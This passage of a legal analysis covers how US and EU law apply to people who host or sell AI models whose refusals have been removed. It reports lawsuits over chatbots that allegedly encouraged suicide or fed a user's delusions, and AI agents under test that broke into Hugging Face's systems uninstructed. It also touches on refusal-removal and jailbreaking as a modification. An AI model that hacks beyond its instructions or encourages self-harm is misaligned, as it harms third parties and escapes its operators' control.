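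The ruling is a particular problem for AI hosts because their requests for early dismissal are more likely to fail. Crowell & Moring note that in both *Forrest* and *Bouck* the court treated the size of Meta's contribution as a question of fact, which a judge usually cannot resolve from the complaint alone. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says that courts more generally are reluctant to apply the statute this early in generative AI cases. A host that is entitled to immunity could therefore still have to go through discovery and a trial to get it.

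### How the three operators who run a model would fare

The owner of an open home server has the best claim to immunity. The owner did not invite the stranger who used it, write the prompt or intend to serve the public, and a stranger may have loaded the model. If the stranger also dictated the harmful content, the owner supplied little more than a computer. But a claimant would probably sue over the decision to leave the machine open, and a court could find that such a claim does not treat the owner as a publisher, in which case Section 230 would not protect the owner.

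The free public site is harder to defend because its owner selected the models and set out to give strangers their output. Charging nothing doesn't help, since the statute doesn't distinguish between free and paid services. For text, the owner would have a reasonable argument for protection if users supplied the harmful content themselves. For a sexual image made from an ordinary photograph, the user supplies the face and the request, but the model produces the nudity. A court that followed *Bouck* would probably see the image as partly the site's creation. If the image shows a child, Section 230 gives no protection against a federal prosecution.

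The paid service is the least likely to keep immunity. It removed the refusals, runs the modified model and sells access to it, so it cannot say that the tool was someone else's. Advertising the lack of refusals would further help the claimant's argument. The service has its best chance of immunity if the model only translated or reformatted something a customer wrote.

### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Hawley has continued to call for the repeal of all of Section 230. A data-privacy lawyer told Fortune that Hawley had expected courts to apply the existing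 protection as broadly as possible, but *Forrest* and *Bouck* suggest that trial judges read it more narrowly.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit was still quoting Section 230's main provision in its original words. Other AI legislation was also struggling in Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A House Democrat has floated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A law aimed at developers might not cover someone who only runs a model that others built.

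## Without immunity, when is a US host liable or guilty of a crime?

Losing Section 230 immunity lets a claim go ahead, but it does not make the host liable. Roommates.com, for example, lost its immunity and still won its case. The claimant must still prove a recognised legal wrong, and the wrongs that best fit a host require proof that it owed the injured person a duty or knew what its user was doing. Both are hard to prove against someone who runs a model for anonymous strangers and keeps no records. Most small hosts face more legal risk from a few specific statutes, especially those on sexual images, than from these claims.

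### Negligence

State courts set the details of negligence law, which vary, but the elements of duty, breach, causation and injury are much the same across the country.

People usually owe others reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they usually have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person unless they have a special relationship with one of the two, as a psychotherapist has with a patient. A host would argue that it only failed to stop a criminal it had never met. The claimant would argue that the host created the risk by offering the public a model that refuses nothing, and that doing so without filters was careless conduct, just as driving without braking is. The claimant's description is more accurate for a free public site, which invites strangers to use the model. It fits an open home server less well, because the owner invited nobody.

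A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling that OpenAI had no duty to warn would only partly help the host of an uncensored model, because a claimant could still argue that offering the model to the public was careless in itself.

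A host breaches the duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Setting a password on a home server takes almost no effort, so even a small risk would justify it. A filter is a greater burden because it uses computing power and blocks some legitimate requests. Nobody can put a figure on P for a single host, but L is large for a sexual image of a child or working instructions for a weapon, so a filter for those categories is easy to justify.

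Removing a model's refusals is not necessarily a breach of the duty of care. A security firm that runs an uncensored model for vetted staff may be acting reasonably. Opening the model to anonymous users without other safeguards is more likely to be careless. A host that removed the refusals but added user accounts and a narrow filter could therefore have a better defence than one that downloaded the same model, already altered, and added nothing. The second host could argue that someone else removed the refusals, but that would be a weak defence because it chose the model and controlled the service.

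The claimant then has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the host's carelessness. To do this, the claimant must trace the harmful output to the host and show that the user would not have found equivalent help elsewhere. For text, showing the lack of an alternative is often very difficult, because ordinary chatbots also comply with many dangerous requests. It is easier for a sexual image of a real person, because that image came from one machine and its existence is a large part of the injury.

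A host of an uncensored model also loses a defence that developers have. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) suggests that a developer could argue that a user's elaborate prompts or fine-tuning broke the causal link between the original model and the harm. That argument works because the user had to defeat safeguards, which an uncensored model doesn't have.

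Courts may still treat the user's deliberate crime as the legal cause of the injury and find the host not liable. They are less willing to do so when that crime is exactly the risk that made the host's conduct careless. Courts have disagreed about this in cases about stolen vehicles. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held a truck's owner liable after an employee left the key in the ignition and a thief ran someone over. Many state courts refused to follow that decision, reasoning that theft is a foreseeable result of leaving a key in a car, but the thief's bad driving is not.

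The open home server resembles the truck. Its owner might foresee that strangers would use the machine for free, but that is different from foreseeing a particular fraud or attack. A host who has received complaints about a user, or who advertises help with things that are usually crimes, will find it much harder to claim that they didn't foresee the crime.

### Is a hosted model a product?

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may try strict product liability. In most states it applies only to defendants in the business of selling or distributing the kind of product that caused the harm. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading decision on whether a chatbot is a product.

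Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that Garcia argued the companies were strictly liable because they had failed to prevent harm to minors from foreseeable use.

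In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Courts had already drawn a similar line in social media cases, where, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), claimants challenged design features, including endless scrolling and the lack of age checks, rather than users' posts. A claimant would do better to sue a host over a missing age check or filter than over a particular paragraph the model wrote.

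The case never reached trial. Court filings in January 2026 disclosed a settlement in principle, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in them. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement also covered Google and Character.AI's two founders, and that the defendants settled four other cases. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* overstates the outcome when it concludes that the cases "established" that chatbot apps can be products. One trial judge said so at an early stage, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

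Later cases have not settled the point either. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and more private claimants sued the company in a single week of October 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

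One of the pending cases is closer to what a host would face, because the person killed was not the user. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the suit's allegation that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling was about overlap with a similar case in state court and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

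A court can also give a host orders before deciding whether it is liable. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI could comply because ChatGPT has user accounts. A free public site without accounts would have no reliable way to exclude one person, so a judge who took the danger seriously might consider a broader order.

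Of the four example operators, only the paid service is an obvious target for strict liability, because it is in business and altered the model. It could argue that it provides a service and not a product, but *Garcia* makes that argument harder. Strict liability is for commercial sellers, so an unpaid hobbyist is usually outside it. A company that gives a product away to promote its business can still be strictly liable, but the free public site has no business to promote. The same reasoning protects an uploader who earns nothing from the model.

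The paid service would also have trouble disputing the defect. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The original model, with its refusals, was an alternative that existed before the service changed anything. The service would reply that its customers pay to avoid those refusals, and that a version with all of them would be useless for testing security. That is a fair reason to remove broad refusals, but not narrow ones. Abliteration, for example, sells an uncensored model but says it will still refuse to describe child sexual abuse.

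### Helping with someone else's wrong

A claimant may also argue that the host helped the user commit a wrong. The Supreme Court has interpreted this kind of liability narrowly in two recent cases about online services.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a person killed in a 2017 Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The companies knew in general terms that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had provided the same service to the group as to everyone else, and nothing tied that service closely to the attack.

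The Court contrasted this with *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. An appeals court held the burglar's partner liable for the death, even though she was not there, because she had kept the accounts for the stolen goods for years and knew what her help was for. The more a defendant knows and the more closely it is involved, the less direct its help with the particular wrong has to be.

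Most hosts are closer to Twitter than to the burglar's partner, since they serve everyone alike and don't know what any one user is planning. But *Taamneh* left open that a supplier could be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. The Court's example was a wholesaler that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. A claimant would argue that an uncensored model is also an especially dangerous product. The comparison is imperfect, because the law strictly controlled morphine but does not control uncensored models, and because the wholesaler could tell from the size of the orders what one customer was doing.

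In the second case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving subscribers after receiving notices that they were sharing music illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. A provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

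All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined this reasoning (Schmitz, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left room for other forms of secondary liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). The law firm Knobbe Martens sees possible implications for generative AI services, but these would apply directly to a host only in copyright cases. State courts have their own rules on helping with fraud or harassment, and many require only that the defendant actually knew of the wrong and substantially assisted it, without proof that the defendant wanted it to succeed.

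Advertising a model as uncensored probably doesn't show unlawful intent on its own, and *Cox* is still a useful guide on this question. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the ruling found that internet access was not tailored to infringement because it has substantial lawful uses. The same is true of a model without refusals, which people also use for security testing and fiction.

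The uses a host advertises matter more. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court found evidence of intent in how two file-sharing companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. The companies had also made no effort to filter out infringing files, which the Court said added to the evidence but would not have been enough by itself. For a host, advertising that a model "writes phishing emails that banks can't spot" is clear evidence of intent, whereas "no refusals" is ambiguous. Once a host has advertised a criminal use, its lack of filters becomes further evidence against it.

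### A fraud script from the free public site

Suppose a stranger uses the free public site to write a phone script in which the caller pretends to work for a bank. The stranger reads it to a retired teacher, who transfers $20,000. Police arrest the stranger and find the script and a browser history that includes the site. The stranger has no money left, so the teacher sues the site's owner. Assume Section 230 does not apply.

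The negligence claim is most likely to fail on the question of duty. The teacher lost money but suffered no physical injury, and American courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood, even though the gas company's alleged carelessness was a much more direct cause of loss than any carelessness by the site owner. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a bank owed no duty to a non-customer who was cheated by a fraudster using an account there. The site owner had even less connection to the teacher than the bank had to that man.

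Even if a court did find a duty, causation would be hard to prove. Security calls from banks are common, so an ordinary chatbot might well write a script for one if the user claimed to be training staff. Breach is also doubtful, because a filter might not flag such a request as fraud.

The teacher's other claims are no stronger. Strict product liability does not normally cover purely financial loss, and the owner is not a commercial seller. A claim for helping with the fraud would cover lost money, but the owner did not know about the fraud. That claim would be serious if an earlier victim had sent the owner evidence and the owner had kept serving the same fraudster.

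If the stranger had instead obtained instructions for a poison and used them, the claimant would have a physical injury and a better argument that the host owed a duty of care. The parties would then dispute causation and the user's crime. The fraud victim, however, probably recovers nothing. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators about such outcomes, telling them that existing liability law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

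### Crimes that a host can commit

The most serious criminal risk for anyone hosting an image generator comes from federal law on child sexual abuse material. It covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered images of an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children who do not exist. Producing, distributing and receiving this material can each be a crime, and a server that sends an image to its user distributes it in the ordinary sense of the word.

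The prosecution must prove that the host knew. A host who never looks at the output therefore has a defence, but it has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Keeping no logs to protect users' privacy does not meet that test, but switching the logs off after seeing what users were making might.

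Federal law also requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it, though they don't have to search for it. The duty covers services that offer the public "computer storage or processing", which describes a hosted model well, and there is no exemption for small or unpaid services. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars.

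The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. The obvious defendant is the user who posts the image. Returning an image only to the user who requested it may not count as publishing, but a host who puts users' images in a public gallery, knowing what they show, is much more exposed to prosecution.

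Since May 2026 the Act has also required certain platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for content from users, and to those that publish non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. A free public site with a gallery and comments could well count as a forum. A site that generates an image, sends it to the user and keeps no copy probably doesn't, and it would have nothing to remove. The duty therefore has no effect on some of the services that make the images, and it also does nothing about an open home server or an uploader who publishes only weights.

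Computer crime law is less of a threat to hosts. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without permission or damage them. If a user uses a hosted model to write malware and attacks a company with it, the user commits the offence. Prosecutors could charge the host with aiding it, but would have to prove that the host intended to help the crime succeed.

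Liability is harder to settle when the model does the hacking itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone instructing them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not bring charges over such an attack under the current statute. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that a claim of ignorance becomes less believable after several incidents. That argument is stronger against OpenAI, which studies its own agents, than against a hobbyist whose open server happens to offer a model that can use tools.

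A civil case may test another basis for liability, California's computer-access law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, has sued OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

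### State AI laws and their thresholds

Some state laws apply to hosts of any size. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers any person who makes one available to users in the state. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. Operators have further duties to users they know are children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a narrower companion law, which its attorney general enforces.

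Whether these laws apply depends on how a service works. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Role-play is a common use of uncensored models, and a site offering romantic role-play with characters that remember the user easily fits this definition. A plain text box that saves nothing after the user closes the page probably does not.

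AB 621 also strengthened California's law on sexual deepfakes in 2025. Victims can now sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly help with making or disclosing such images, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. The owner of a free public site who leaves an image generator unfiltered after several complaints about "undressed" photographs could be reckless without wanting anyone to make them. A Californian claimant suing over sexual images may therefore not face the obstacles that would defeat the retired teacher.

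The two best-known state laws on AI safety don't apply to small hosts. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A home graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach that total. The law counts later alterations towards the threshold, but the developer must have used that much computing itself, so someone who only removes refusals from a very large model is not treated as having used the computing that went into training it.

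New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar computing threshold, and amendments agreed with the governor added the same $500 million revenue test. Both laws were written to address catastrophic risks at the largest companies. At least one federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, also has a $500 million threshold, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office (2026). It would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models.

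Federal law could still displace some of these state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one told officials to exempt state child-safety laws from the national legislation they were to propose. Senator Chris Murphy's office calls the policy a moratorium on state AI laws and has announced a bill to reverse it. In early October 2026, LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* still referred to a national AI law as theoretical.

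### The senators' proposals

The Hugging Face break-in and later incidents prompted a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage. The day before, he had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

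Hawley is working on the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. LaCasse describes the bill as planned, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had introduced it. According to a Taiwanese news article, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knowingly let an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

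These terms could matter more to small hosts than SB 53 does because, as reported, they have no revenue threshold. An uploader who publishes a modified model that can hack has removed precautions on purpose, and "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But this depends on whether the final text treats someone who alters a model as its developer, and on whether a set of weights counts as an agent before anyone connects it to tools. The owner of an open home server would be safer, because the terms apply to an operator only if they know about the risk.

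Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at the hearing, thinks existing tort law can adapt to many AI cases, but that the need to prove intent limits criminal law. LaCasse reports that Ohm also proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. A host would count as a deployer in the usual sense of the word, so victims of such an incident would not have to prove that the host had breached a duty of care. The proposal would not help someone who had only lost money.

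Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Deployers who substantially modify a system could also be liable, and the paid service would fit that description. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this and a companion proposal would set back American AI and the economy.

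Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has made more progress. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Other proposals focus on developers, including the House draft on suing them, the CLAIM Act (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

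## Does the EU AI Act place duties on a small host?

The EU's AI Act clearly places duties on the paid service, and almost none on the open home server or the uploader. Its effect on the free public site is uncertain, because much of the Act depends on whether an activity is commercial, and the site's owner earns nothing. Unlike the Senate bills, the Act is already law. The EU adopted it in 2024, and its rules have been taking effect in stages since February 2025.

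The Act does not forbid removing a model's refusals. But since 2 December 2026 it has banned some AI systems that can make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. A host can break this ban by offering an image generator without adequate safeguards.

### Providers and deployers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, as the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The uploader publishes a model, while the other three operators run systems.

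A *provider* develops a system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The paid service is the provider of its chatbot. The owner of the free public site also fits this part of the definition, because they assembled a system from downloaded parts and gave it the site's name.

Hosting a downloaded model does not usually make someone its provider, because the developer has already put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make an exception if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. In that case, whoever builds the model into a system for EU users counts as the model's provider. Tencent, for example, has released models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, and a small host who overlooked such a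 licence could take on a model developer's duties. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

The AI Act defines a *deployer* as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The exception covers the owner of the open home server, who runs the model for private use. Strangers' use of the machine doesn't make the owner's use professional. The Act therefore doesn't require the owner to set a password.

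The personal-use exception covers only deployers, so a hobbyist who counts as a provider cannot rely on it. The Commission also interprets it narrowly. In draft guidance from May 2026, it said that someone who makes a deepfake of a mayor and posts it publicly is not engaged in purely personal use. EU data protection law has a similar exception, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that it does not cover publishing personal data online where anyone can see it. By analogy, running a free public site is probably not a personal activity either.

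### Is an unpaid public site a commercial activity?

A provider *places* a system or model *on the market* by making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A free service can therefore be commercial, such as a search engine funded by advertising. It is less clear how this applies to a free service with no business behind it.

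The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository and building it into a chatbot on a website. None mentions payment. But the Commission wants these examples read alongside its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, which limits commercial activity to supply in a business-related context. Whether supply is commercial depends on factors such as how regular it is, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by hobbyists normally doesn't count as commercial.

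An uploader who publishes one altered model as a hobby has a good argument for falling outside the Act, but someone who publishes free models to advertise paid work does not. A free public site is harder to classify. Its owner runs no business, but anyone can use the site at any hour, so the activity is hard to describe as occasional.

Even if the site is not commercial, its owner might be a provider by *putting a system into service*. This means supplying it in the EU for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use. The definition doesn't mention commercial activity. The owner could argue that the visitors are private individuals, whom the Act doesn't count as deployers, and that serving strangers is not the owner's own use.

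Read literally, the Act supports that reply. A free, non-commercial service for private individuals would fall outside both definitions, but only until a journalist or security consultant used the site for work, because that visitor would be a deployer. It would be strange for the owner's duties to depend on one visitor's job. A court might avoid that result by treating the running of a public site as the owner's own use, but the owner can't be sure until the Court of Justice rules on the point.

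### What the open-source exemptions leave in place

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which lists banned practices, or Article 50, which covers transparency. Those two articles contain the rules most likely to affect a small host, so publishing a hosted service's code under such a licence does little to reduce the host's duties.

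A separate exemption for general-purpose models is more useful. It frees their providers from keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing information for businesses that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model, and the provider must not make money from access to it. The Commission counts some indirect income as making money. For example, a provider does not qualify if it offers the model only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless it is strictly for the model's security.

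The paid service sells access and has no reason to publish its weights, so it would not qualify. The uploader usually would, if the original developer's licence allows it. Some licences require special permission for products with more than a certain number of users, and the Commission does not regard these licences as free and open-source. An uploader can't get around that by attaching a more permissive licence to the altered copy.

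### When does altering a model make someone its provider?

The uploader and the paid service both alter a model, so either could become the provider of the altered version. Under the Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. The Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

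For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the developer trains the model on. Each token takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

A hypothetical model has 24 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. A modifier fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 100 million tokens.

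| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) | about 1.15 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 1.15 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | about 3.8 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning uses about 1/27,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in about 40 hours but would take about 120 years to reach the threshold.

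If modifiers can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tuning in the example would still use only about 1/2,300 of the lower threshold.

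The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A modifier who did reach it with an ordinary model would have to document only the modification. If the altered model was open-source, they would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data used in the modification. Neither duty would require them to restore any refusals.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must update a model's documentation after a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. It suggests an exception, based on the Blue Guide, for modifiers who market the result under their own name. Uploaders commonly do this, since they publish from their own accounts and often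 rename the model. But the Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change, so a new name alone probably doesn't make an uploader a provider.

### Could removing refusals be a significant change in risk?

The one-third figure is only an indication, and Orrick notes that other facts could also show a significant change. A European Commission Q&A page presents the figure more strictly, as the point at which modifiers become providers.

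The amount of computing used is a poor measure of what changes when someone removes a model's refusals. In Anthropic's test on GLM-5.3, the refusals almost disappeared and the risk of misuse grew, but the model's capabilities barely changed. The guidelines list systemic risk as an alternative to capabilities, so a significant change in that risk alone should be enough. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that goes further, classing jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and related interventions as substantial modifications.

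However, the Act defines "systemic risk" narrowly, as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a model must have these capabilities to fall into the systemic-risk category, but it must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

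Training the 24-billion-parameter model took about a ninth of that computing, and removing its refusals doesn't give it new capabilities. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but it would need evidence of equivalent capabilities or impact. The argument is therefore weak for models most hobbyists can run at home.

The case for duties is stronger for the largest open-weight models, but the Commission's reasoning is still open to objection. It places systemic-risk duties on a modifier on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change in risk, yet anyone who publishes a model's weights today can foresee that someone will remove its refusals. The Future of Life Institute reports that in April 2025 the Commission's AI Office assumed that no third-party modification significantly changed systemic risk. An automated tool has since made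 such modifications much more common.

If the Commission accepted the argument, the modifier would have to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that markets a large model as one that doesn't refuse requests could hardly mitigate those risks without restoring some safeguards.

### A possible high-risk classification

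The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. An uncensored chatbot doesn't seem to be high-risk, but it could become so if its host advertises it too broadly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under draft Commission guidance, a system presented as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses.

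The paid service could therefore have a problem if it advertised a model for "anything you want". Excluding high-risk uses in its terms and advertising would help. A customer who then turned the system into a high-risk one could become the provider, a shift of responsibility that CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes. These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, and the guidance could change before then.

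### Disclosing AI and marking its output

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the article covers systems that interact with people or generate content but doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models. The uploader therefore has no clear duty under it.

Providers must design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. A site called "Uncensored AI Chat" would have little to add, since its name makes this obvious. The duty matters more for AI agents that contact other people. Mayer Brown reports that, in the Commission's view, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The paid service would need to build in these disclosures if it sold an agent that could send emails or make calls.

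Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The method must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, so the provider of a spelling checker doesn't have to mark corrected sentences.

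If a downloaded model does not mark its output, the host has to add a tool that does. The mark could help someone identify a fake image, but it would not have helped the retired teacher in the earlier example, who heard the fraud script over the phone.

Deployers have a separate duty to disclose that deepfakes, and some text published to inform the public, were made with AI. This duty would usually fall on a professional user who publishes the material, not on the host whose service generated it. A host who published deepfakes in the site's own gallery could also have this duty.

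### The ban on sexual images

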